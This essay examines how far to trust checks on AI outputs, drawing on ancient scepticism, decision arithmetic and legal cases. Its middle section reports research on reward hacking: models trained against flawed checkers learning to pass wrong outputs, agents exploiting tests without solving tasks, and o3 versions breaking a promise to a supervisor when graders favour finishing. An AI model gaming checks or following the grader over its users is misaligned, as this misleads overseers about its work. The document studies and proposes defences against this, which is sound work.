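An AI model can help with the estimates. It could calculate from the shop's accounts that a typical customer spends 200 a year and stays for five years, so losing one costs about 1,000 in sales. That may well be more accurate than the manager's guess. But the older Mr Reed may also be the friend who lent her the money to open the shop, and this isn't in any record. Even with complete records, somebody has to decide how bad it is to insult one old friend compared with posting 400 unnecessary catalogues. A model can prompt the manager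 for her answer or predict it, but the right answer depends on what she cares about.

Her figure doesn't have to be precise. In the example above, the check pays if L is more than about 2,850, so she only needs to know whether L is above or below that. If L is close to 2,850, choosing wrongly costs little because the gain from checking is near zero. The exception is a loss from which the shop couldn't recover. A 3 percent chance of losing 10,000 averages out to a loss of 300, but for a shop that would close if it lost 10,000, that chance is much worse than a certain loss of 300.

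The other difficulty is estimating p, because a figure of 97 percent is an average over many cases and the one at hand may be unusual. Suppose that one database in 50 contains many relatives who share a name and an address, and that the program is right only half the time on these and about 98 percent of the time on the rest. The average is still 97 percent. If L is 10,000, an output needs a better than 91 percent chance of being right. On an ordinary database, the program's 98 percent is well above that. On an unusual one, even a program that has passed the check has only an 83 percent chance of being right, so the shop shouldn't run it without further evidence. A system that fails to recognise the unusual database will put that chance at 99.4 percent.

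Software can flag a database that differs from earlier ones in a way it already measures, such as the number of people per address. A model asked in general terms whether anything looks odd might notice that one Thomas Reed was born in 1951 and the other in 1979, and current models would probably do this quite often. An experienced helmsman has a similar advantage over a table of past crossings, because he can see that a ship is sitting unusually low in the water even if the table doesn't record that. The model's confidence is a poorer guide than asking it whether anything looks odd, because its confidence can stay high on a database that looks easy but isn't.

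A firm that runs such programs for many shops can find out how often it misses unusual cases by fully checking a random sample of the databases that looked ordinary. The sample has to be fairly large. If one in 50 of these databases is unusual, a sample of ten has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of a hundred has about an 87 percent chance.

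## Outputs trained to pass the checks

Inspecting the coil in the dark room does not change what it is. Snakes do not learn to lie still when prodded, so a test that has worked on a hundred coils will probably work on the next. But if developers use a checker to train a model, the model can change in response to the checker. The checker's verdicts then shape later outputs, including those it is supposed to judge.

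The shop manager's trial run does not change the model that wrote her program. But if she sends each failed program back with its error message until one passes, the model may fix only the faults her trial reveals. Training does something similar on a much larger scale.

### How a checker's mistakes enter the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and a checker scores each attempt. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like those scoring above average for that task become more likely and attempts like those scoring below average become less likely. This process repeats over many tasks.

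The training software uses only the score, so if the checker accepts a wrong attempt, training strengthens whatever produced it, just as it would for a right one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to describe this process. In that equation, how far a behaviour spreads depends on how common it was at the start and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Using both factors gave better predictions than using the starting frequency alone.

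Suppose the firm that copies invoices trains its model on smudged scans. The model copies the items and the total, and a checker passes the entry if the copied items add up to the copied total. A misread total usually fails, but it passes if the model also gets an item wrong by the same amount, for example by writing 850 for an item of 670 and 1,750 for a total of 1,570.

Before training, the checker passes 34 of 680 wrong entries, a false-pass rate of 5 percent. Suppose each of five rounds of training doubles the number of passing entries relative to failing ones. The middle column of the table shows the result per 1,000 entries. The last column assumes that the number of right entries still doubles each round but the number of wrong entries that add up quadruples, because changing an item to make the entry add up is easier than learning to read a smudged digit.

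| | Before training | After, if both kinds of passing entry spread equally fast | After, if wrong entries that add up spread faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 320 | 855 | 224 |
| Wrong, and the figures don't add up | 646 | 54 | 14 |
| Wrong, but the figures add up | 34 | 91 | 762 |
| Entries that pass | 354 | 946 | 986 |
| False-pass rate | 5% | 63% | 98% |

In the middle column, the model has improved a great deal, but 145 entries are still wrong. A firm that relied on the original 5 percent would expect the checker to pass about 7 of them, but it passes 91. The checker's rule hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the wrong entries it could catch, so it can't catch most of those that remain.

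In the last column, nearly 99 percent of entries pass, but the share that is correct has fallen from 32 percent to 22 percent. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would think the training had gone very well.

### When it happens and when it doesn't

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments with mistakes planted in the checker. One checker accepted any number close enough to the right answer, whether too high or too low, and training drove its false-pass rate close to 100 percent. The researchers then halved the accepted range of wrong answers by allowing errors on only one side. The narrower checker had a lower false-pass rate at the start but produced a worse model, apparently because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

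Training can work well when the checker has no such gaps. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model began with a true score of 0.731. After 150 steps of training against an exact checker, it averaged 0.871 on new problems. When it trained against a laxer checker, that checker gave it a score of 0.940, but its true score had fallen to 0.667 and it had learned to pad its answers. A third checker, which looked only at the final outcome, gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because training needs differences between scores.

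The decline can start late. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs in which AI checkers scored medical answers against lists of criteria. With a weak checker, the model's results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger checker, the results were still improving at the end of training.

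Ordinary gaps in test suites may do much less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares two groups of models trained on short programming tasks, one with tests that let some wrong programs through and the other with stricter tests. After 400 training steps, with five runs per group, the models trained with stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any advantage below 1.5 points as small, and their upper estimate was 0.75.

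These results are consistent with each other if the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than the number, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, concludes. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or ruin it, while mistakes tied to particular tasks do gradual or limited damage. A missing test for one short program probably belongs with the last group, because a wrong program that slips through teaches the model little about other programs. By contrast, a model that learns to pass by making the figures add up can do so on every invoice.

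The review also warns that nearly all published error rates for checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, so they may understate how many false passes a model learns to produce. Nobody has measured this effect directly in ordinary training. In a related result, one checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

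### Good marks and unfinished work

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far AI agents satisfy tests without completing the task. Each agent receives a description of a program and a set of visible tests, which check the program's features one at a time. Hidden tests use the same features in combination, as a real user would. For a shop's order system, one visible test might apply a discount and another might cancel an order, while a hidden test might cancel a discounted order and check the refund.

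Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. For example, a gap of 10 points for a 2,000-line program would grow to about 38 points at 20,000 lines, and a person is least likely to read the code when the program is that long.

SpecBench treats the whole gap as a measure of gaming the tests. Some of it is probably due to limited ability instead, since combining features is harder than building them separately, and smaller models had larger gaps. An agent that stops when the visible tests pass may produce the same program as one that can't do any better.

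*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines models' attempts and finds that some exploit tests to get credit for tasks they haven't solved. The models differ in whether they do this, how often, and how far they go. Some recognised that they were in a test environment and carried on. Developers train and evaluate such models largely with hidden tests, so a model that passes without solving the task can be rewarded in training and score well in evaluation.

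### Following the grader

A model could learn a separate trick for each checker, or it could learn to work out what the grader (whatever scores its output) will reward. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what graders reward from what users prefer by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, saying that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another. A second set reversed the preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the copies' code. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double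 quotation marks, so the model had no other obvious reason to switch.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

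In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. One copy of the model was given documents saying that graders reward finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said graders reward finishing | Broke it when they said graders reward honesty |
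|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the other version in the first column and more honest in the second. An examiner whose test plainly rewarded honesty would have preferred the late version.

The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced the habit, or the documents may have been unsuitable for the model. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their documents to work, warn that a null result on a new model could have the second explanation.

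They also tested another group's model, whose training had rewarded tampering with tests. This model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model, although the documents never mentioned the tampering. Learning to cheat on particular tests seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

### Why the habit might spread

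*Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how reward-seeking could come to dominate. A model can score well on each kind of task through a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about the grader, and it gets better at whichever it practises. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, the model practises a skill that works on only one of them in 1 percent of the training, but it could practise reasoning about the grader in all of it.

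In this model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, as long as the tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more varied they must be. The argument also assumes that reasoning about the grader earns higher scores on average at the start, and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. Readers of the post questioned how much the argument shows, since arithmetic also helps with many kinds of task and nobody minds an AI model learning it. They also noted that thinking about the grader takes effort, which may not be worthwhile if the model still needs the specific skill to produce what the grader rewards.

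In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues replace such arguments with quantities that researchers can measure during training. Their framework describes which pressures make a trait more common, and they checked it on several models and training methods.

Adding varied tasks is a standard way for developers to get rid of narrow tricks. Training on receipts, contracts and letters as well as invoices, for example, would give the model less practice at making totals add up. But if *Physics of RL* is right about variety, it could also give the model more practice at working out what each checker looks for.

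### The man outside Whelan's

Carneades' contemporaries knew about deliberate deception. Dillon distinguishes objects that are naturally hard to recognise, such as a toad that looks like a stone, from deceptive ones, such as wax fruit. Diogenes Laertius says that a King Ptolemy fooled the Stoic Sphaerus with wax pomegranates. Someone had made them to look real, so picking one up would probably have exposed it.

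The toad is the better comparison for a trained model. Nobody designed the toad's appearance, but over many generations predators ate the toads they could spot, much as training removes the outputs a checker can catch. A model's outputs can likewise deceive without anyone intending them to.

Carneades also faced opponents who were trained to persuade. The Stoics counted rhetoric as part of logic, and Athens chose philosophers to plead its case in Rome. An argument, unlike a rope, comes from someone who may know what the listener finds plausible. If the story that Carneades spoke in Rome both for and against justice is true, at least one of his speeches made a false conclusion sound plausible.

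Sextus' questions about dull eyesight, murky air and distance cover accidental causes of error, but not whether anyone has arranged the impression or would gain from it.

Dillon's clever impersonator, who is out to confuse Socrates' friends, shows what the third degree can add. When a colleague asks Socrates why he was at Whelan's, he says that the man he went to meet suddenly remembered an urgent engagement and left. An impostor could say the same, and the only person who could confirm it has gone. The colleague should find that man, or ask at O'Neill's whether Socrates is in his usual corner. Sextus' rule of cross-questioning witnesses about each other's testimony helps here because the impostor doesn't control what the others say.

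An impostor who gets one evening will probably slip up somewhere. But suppose he could meet the same colleague a thousand times, learning each time whether he had passed, while the colleague remembered none of the meetings. If the questions stayed the same, he would gradually learn acceptable answers. By the end, you couldn't tell from his passes whether he knew a great deal about Socrates or only about what satisfies this colleague.

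### Checks the training hasn't reached

One remedy is to keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the result, as HealthBench was used in the medical runs. Training did not reward the model for its HealthBench score, so a developer could see the decline after step 200 and return to the earlier version. A clerk could do the same for the firm by comparing a sample of entries that passed with the paper invoices. Out of 100 such entries, the clerk would find about 10 wrong in the case shown in the middle column of the invoice table and about 77 wrong in the case shown in the last column.

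Keeping a check out of training means that the model is not trained directly to pass it, but developers can still use its results to select a model. Suppose a faulty model has a 5 percent chance of passing the reserved check, and the developers keep training new versions until one passes. If every version is faulty and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64 percent.

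A reserved check also gives less protection against a model that has learned to satisfy graders in general, because the model may treat the check as another grader. Models increasingly identify situations as likely tests, so good behaviour on a recognisable test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Fresh tests help with selection, since no earlier version has had a chance to pass them by luck. They can also find faults in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes generating many outputs and looking for any that the checker accepts but a stricter one rejects. Developers can then repair the checker before training reinforces its mistakes. A search that finds none covers only the outputs generated, and training may produce others, so it makes sense to repeat the search on the trained model's outputs. If the model has already learned to misbehave,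 a better checker can reduce the misbehaviour. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, changes to what training rewarded cut misbehaviour about as much as the equation predicted.

Dillon thinks that Carneades drew on the example of Socrates, who was confident in his ethical principles because he had argued for years with anyone willing and nobody had refuted him. His opponents raised objections he hadn't chosen, and a fresh test of an AI model is useful for the same reason. But a brilliant debater can also win with a false thesis if his opponents miss the flaw, so the people testing a model need to be good enough to find the flaws in its outputs. A test also stops being fresh once somebody uses it for training or selection.

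The strongest protection comes from checks that are very hard to pass with a wrong output. If training rewards only proofs that Lean's kernel accepts, almost all the proofs it reinforces will be valid, except any that exploit a bug like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Without such a bug, even a model that becomes very skilled at satisfying the kernel can do so only by proving the theorem.

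The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. If the model also writes the statement, training can favour statements that are easy to prove, including ones too weak to express what the user meant. That could not happen with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had already written its Lean statement for Mathlib. A shop that wanted a proof that its program deletes only duplicates would first have to define a duplicate exactly. If the model learned to prove the program correct under the wrong definition, the program would still delete the father's account.

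## Who tests, who acts and who answers for the result

The man in the dark room sees the coil, prods it and decides what it is, and he gets bitten if he mistakes a snake for a rope. In the shop, a language model writes the program that removes duplicates, a second model reads the code and the manager approves it, but the mistake harms the older Thomas Reed, who loses his account.

Dividing the work like this can leave the decision to check with someone who bears only part of the loss from a mistake, whereas the man with the stick would be bitten himself. In the earlier example of a check that costs 20, checking pays only if a mistake costs more than about 2,850. Suppose a mistake costs the shop 500 in staff time and costs its customers 4,000 because their orders and warranty claims fail before anyone restores the records. If the manager counts only the shop's loss, the check loses about 57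 on average, so she skips it. If she counts the whole 4,500, it gains about 40.

An employee can also be too strict. If she is blamed for every wrong program she approves, and not thanked for the right ones, she has a reason to refuse far too many.

The person who acts also has less evidence. The manager sees a report on a screen that the program passed. Sextus' questions about dull eyesight and murky air still matter, but they now apply to an examination she didn't carry out.

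### Taking a machine's word

People usually handle second-hand claims by judging the source. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus asks whether they can do this with programs like ChatGPT. Magnus finds a chatbot's output closer to testimony than to other familiar sources of knowledge, such as perception, memory and reasoning. When a student mentions being from Vermont, Magnus believes it, assuming that the student knows this and is sincere. But Magnus argues that a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it has neither the knowledge nor the sincerity that testimony requires.

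Some machine output doesn't raise this difficulty. Magnus is content to believe a retailer's website when it lists a product as out of stock. A report that a program passed eleven tests is similar, because simple software compared the results with the expected ones. A second model's verdict that the code "looks correct" is more like the word of a stranger.

Magnus describes five ways to judge a source and finds that none of them works fully on chatbots. One is reputation, but Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk and no separate model of what they talk about. Another is whether the source writes like an expert, which a chatbot does whether or not it is right.

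A third check is whether the claim itself is believable. This works only for rejecting claims. ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader can see that this is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. A believable answer deserves less trust from a chatbot than from a person, because a chatbot doesn't reliably mark its guesses as guesses.

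A fourth is to try the source on questions whose answers you already know. This works fairly well with a person, since it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours did. It would probably be less of a coincidence with a chatbot, which does best on much-discussed topics, because users are likely to know about those too. ChatGPT could answer well about a much-discussed topic related to the thesis and then badly about the thesis itself.

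The last is to consult several sources. Several chatbots may share an error, and someone who will consult a library anyway may not need the chatbot.

Parts of this are out of date, since Magnus' example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and many current systems can look things up and run code. Claude, which found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis under Levent Alpöge's guidance, evidently grasps more than how mathematicians talk. But people believe that proof because kernels checked it, not because the model said it was correct, so Magnus' question about trust is mostly unchanged.

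Someone who thinks a good track record is enough would reply that Magnus asks for too much. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain how. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a related view of computer simulations, arguing that people can trust results nobody could follow step by step if, among other things, the method has a history of success. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, the clerk who has checked 1,000 invoice entries against the paper knows enough to rely on the next one, whether or not the model is sincere.

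Magnus replies that a single accuracy figure for a chatbot means little, because its accuracy varies with the topic, the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and its developer may change it between visits. That is a good objection to relying on a record for "the chatbot" in general, but a weak one when the record is for a fixed version of a model that copies one supplier's invoices, especially if the clerk keeps sampling. Such a record does seem to be enough for narrow, repeated tasks, but a person who asks a chatbot one odd question about a tenancy doesn't have one.

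The user has rarely compiled the record herself. If the manager relies on a software vendor's figure of 97 percent, she is still relying on testimony, but she can at least ask whether the vendor is competent and sincere, as she would with any other source.

### Going along with it or judging it true

If the manager runs the program because it passed, is she following a plausible impression in Carneades' sense? Scholars disagree about what that involves.

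On the weak reading, which Michael Frede, Richard Bett and Myles Burnyeat defend in different forms, following a plausible impression means going along with whatever convinces you. In Frede's version, as Obdrzalek reports it, making a claim commits a person to its truth and to having reasons for it, but merely having a view does not. On this reading, people check more carefully before acting on important matters because it takes more to convince them, not because they think checking brings them closer to the truth.

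On the strong reading, a person who follows a plausible impression has reasons for judging it to be probably true, and does judge it so. Obdrzalek defends this reading, and so does Thorsrud in *Arcesilaus and Carneades*.

The best evidence for the weak reading is a passage in the *Academica* (2.104), where Cicero reports Clitomachus' distinction between accepting nothing as true and refusing even to answer yes or no. The wise man accepts nothing as true, but he still answers questions, follows what is plausible and acts on it, all "without actual assent". Clitomachus also praised Carneades for a nearly Herculean labour in driving assent, like a wild beast, out of people's minds. If to assent is to accept something as true, driving out assent seems to rule out judging any impression true. The weak reading also explains how Carneades could answer the Stoic charge of inaction and still withhold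 assent.

Obdrzalek replies that "assent" in this passage must mean taking something to be certain, because anyone who answers "yes" has agreed to something in the ordinary sense. She admits that this may stretch the word.

Sextus Empiricus gives the strong reading more support. He draws comparisons with doctors, citizens examining candidates and people questioning witnesses, all of whom are making judgments. In the *Outlines*, he also separates two senses of "believe". In the first, a boy believes his tutor by following him without resisting. In the second, a man with no self-control believes a friend who approves of his extravagance, by choice and with strong desire. Sextus says Carneades and Clitomachus believe in the second sense. But Sextus was a rival who wanted the Academics to look committed, so his account deserves somewhat less weight.

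The tests are harder to explain unless they aim at truth. Obdrzalek asks why anyone should examine the air rather than "dance a jig", unless examining the air has more to do with whether the impression is true. Thorsrud likewise argues that people poke the coil to find out whether it is a snake, not to get a more convincing impression. If they only wanted to feel convinced, alcohol might work as well. Thorsrud adds that someone with no view of how things are could never be surprised by how they turn out, yet people are surprised when a convincing impression proves false.

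Clitomachus and Philo disagreed about whether Carneades himself approved of a wise person holding opinions, meaning beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Philo thought he did, while Clitomachus thought he had only argued for it in debate. Obdrzalek points out that they disagreed about whether Carneades meant what he said, and that the evidence doesn't show them disagreeing about what "plausible" meant, so we can't assume that one held the strong reading and the other the weak. Thorsrud suspects that they were partly talking past each other, with Philo thinking of tentative opinions and Clitomachus of the overconfident ones that the Stoics condemned.

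Allen's (2022) account of the two camps in *Radicalism and Moderation in the New Academy* gives another reason to doubt the weak reading. The moderates, probably including Philo, redefined assent so that a person could give it while admitting that he might be wrong. Clitomachus' camp kept the Stoic meaning, a commitment with no allowance for error, and never assented in that sense. They allowed "approval" instead. On this account, approval was about how things really are. It could be firm, could vary with the strength of the evidence, and could extend to questions about nature that had no practical use. If Allen is right, even Clitomachus, the best source for the weak reading, gives it little support. The strong reading makes better sense of the tests, though 2.104 still fits that reading awkwardly.

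### The barometer

Obdrzalek remarks in a footnote that animals and machines use tests too. People differ from barometers, she writes, in that they choose their tests for reasons, because they take the tests to lead to truth.

The weak and strong readings suggest different conclusions about an AI pipeline that produces an output, tests it and acts on a pass, but both conclusions need correcting. On the weak reading, the pipeline would do everything that following the plausible requires. On the strong reading, it would fall short because nothing in it takes the tests to lead to truth.

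Even on the weak reading, a plausible impression has to convince somebody, and a pipeline can delete 400 records overnight without convincing anyone. If passing a check were equivalent to conviction because it leads to action, a thermostat would also follow the plausible. Obdrzalek makes a similar complaint about animals and treats it as a reason to reject the weak reading.

The strong reading requires a reason for each test, but it doesn't require a person to be present whenever the test runs. If the manager chose the trial run because it would reveal wrongly deleted customers, her reason covers the next fifty runs too. It stops covering them when circumstances change, for instance when the shop takes over another shop's customers in a village where half the families share a surname. The man with the stick likewise chose his test for a particular coil on a cold night. Automation can repeat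 a test indefinitely, but a person or a system has to detect when the reason for it no longer applies.

An AI system might be able to meet Obdrzalek's condition. A barometer is a poor comparison for an agent that can devise a test it has never run and explain which of two possibilities the test would rule out. Whether such an agent takes its test to lead to truth depends on whether it has beliefs. Magnus denies that chatbots have beliefs in the usual sense, but he leaves the ultimate nature of belief open. A more practical worry is that a model trained against graders may choose tests because they are likely to produce a pass, yet could give the same explanation as a model seeking the truth. It would then fail the condition even if it had beliefs and reasons, because its reasons would be the wrong ones. An employee who picks an easy test to meet a deadline fails for the same reason.

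### Who checks the checker

A pass is only as reliable as the checker that gave it, so someone should test the checker, and whoever does that should be checked too.

Sextus raises a similar objection to Carneades near the end of the book that describes the three degrees. He asks whether plausible impressions are meant to help people live or find the truth. If they are meant for living, he says, the impression isn't enough by itself, because people also need to have observed what makes one impression plausible and another tested. If they are meant for finding the truth, testing defeats itself, because a person who examines each condition begins to suspect that he has left one out. Sextus then turns the Academy's favourite argument against it by saying that a false impression could also be just like the true impression that one's eyes are sound or that the distance is moderate.

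Obdrzalek raises a more basic form of the objection. Carneades' confidence depends on the claim that plausible impressions are true for the most part, but that claim is itself only an impression, and he can't support it with other impressions without circular reasoning. Goldman's view offers a way out because it requires only that the impressions are in fact mostly true, whether or not anyone can show it. But the Academics had refused to let the Stoics argue this way when they demanded to know how a man could be sure he was looking at Cotta and not at a twin he had never heard of.

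The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Carneades* attributes to his theory the fallibilist answer that no amount of checking removes every chance of error, but that people can still be as confident as the circumstances require. They can act even if the series of checks has no end.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose 3 percent of the programs a firm produces are wrong, and each wrong one would cost 10,000. A checker stops 80 percent of the wrong programs and, to keep the sums simple, never blocks a right one. There is a 5 percent chance that the checker has broken unnoticed and passes everything. An audit would reveal this, but it also has a 5 percent chance of being useless, and so on.

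| What someone checks | Chance that it is faulty | Most that the check can save, per 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| The programs | 3% each | 240,000 |
| The checker | 5% | 12,000 |
| The audit of the checker | 5% | 600 |
| The check on that audit | 5% | 30 |

Each further level is worth a twentieth of the one before. If an hour of someone's time costs 50, the firm should audit the checker, probably review the audit, and stop there, because any number of further levels could together save it less than 32.

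The saving shrinks this fast only if the levels fail independently. If the auditor tests the checker with the same list of records that its designer used, the audit may be useless exactly when the checker is broken, and a fresh look at both could be worth thousands. The 5 percent figures also have to be estimated, usually from a record of past failures. This reasoning therefore answers Sextus' objection as far as action is concerned, but not Obdrzalek's. Every record may be misleading, but that possibility gives nobody a reason to run one more check instead of one fewer.

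### Two travellers

If people have to act on checks that may fail, it matters what excuses them when a check fails. Clitomachus' distinction seems to offer a very easy excuse, because a person who never accepted the impression as true can say he made no mistake.

In book 3 of *Against the Academics*, Augustine ridicules the idea that people can't err if they act without assenting. Two travellers are heading for the same place, one who believes anything and one who is careful never to assent. At a crossroads, a shepherd tells them which road to take, and the credulous man takes it. The other laughs at him for assenting so quickly and stays where he is, until a well-dressed man on horseback recommends the other road. The horseman is a trickster. The careful traveller doesn't accept the advice as true, but it seems like the truth and he can't wait there forever, so he follows it. The credulous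 man is soon resting at their destination. The careful one is lost in the woods, but by his own account he hasn't erred, because he never assented.

Augustine's next example is a crime. A young man seduces another man's wife because it seemed plausible to him that he should. Augustine argues that if the traveller is excused because he followed what seemed plausible without assenting to it, then so is the seducer, and so is any murderer who says that he assented to nothing.

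This is hard to answer as an attack on the excuse, because the harm is the same whether or not the person who did it privately reserved judgment. It is less successful as an attack on Carneades, because the supposedly careful traveller isn't careful. The shepherd and the horseman have recommended different roads, so by the standard of the second degree he shouldn't trust either of them yet, but he prefers the horseman because of his clothes. The seducer has even less of a defence, since he has tested nothing even though a great deal is at stake for other people.

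Allen's account of the moderates contains a better excuse, that someone who made the best possible use of the available evidence was right to assent even if the belief turns out to be false. Thorsrud says much the same about Cicero's voyage. If the ship sinks, the traveller can still defend his decision to sail, provided he was no more confident than the situation warranted. The quality of the evidence excuses him, whether he calls his attitude assent or approval.

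Many AI products carry a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. A company that displays this notice but still invites customers to act on the answers is in a position rather like the careful traveller's.

### The airline's chatbot

In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on whether a company was responsible for its chatbot's answer. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the answer linked to, didn't allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

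Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong, so he didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page. The airline had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

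*Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts, and a customer who relied on an obviously absurd answer might do worse than Moffatt did. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* also relied on a chatbot, and they had to pay a fine themselves. The two outcomes are consistent because the airline and the lawyers had both presented a machine's statements to somebody else as their own, and both were held responsible for them.

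By the same reasoning, the shop would answer to Mr Reed, who never saw the program and had no chance to test it. If the shop has to compensate its customers, their 4,000 becomes part of its own loss, which makes the check the manager skipped worth running.
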